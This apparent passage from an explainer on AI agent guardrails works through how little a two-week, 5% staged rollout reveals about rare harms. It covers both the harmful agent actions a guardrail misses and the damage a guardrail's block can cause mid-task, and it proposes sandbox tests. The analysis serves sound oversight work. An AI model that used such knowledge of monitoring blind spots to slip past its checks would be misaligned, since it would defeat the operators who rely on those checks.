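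Even a longer stage with the right measures will usually contain too few rare harms to show whether the guardrail prevents them. Suppose the company enforces the guardrail for 5% of customers for two weeks. That covers about 25,000 actions, of which two or three are harmful. If people notice and report one harm in ten, the chance of receiving no reports is 95% with the guardrail in the example, which catches 80% of harmful actions, and 78% with one that catches nothing. Two weeks without a report are therefore only weak evidence that the guardrail works.

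The same is true of rare harms that the guardrail causes, such as a block that stops an agent halfway through moving a database and leaves the data unusable. The two-week stage would contain about 50 blocks. If none of them caused damage, the team could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of blocks do. If one block in 5,000 causes damage, the stage would have a 1% chance of including a case, while general enforcement would produce one about every two and a half months. The team can look for such failures by interrupting agents at the worst moments in a sandbox, before customers' data is at risk.
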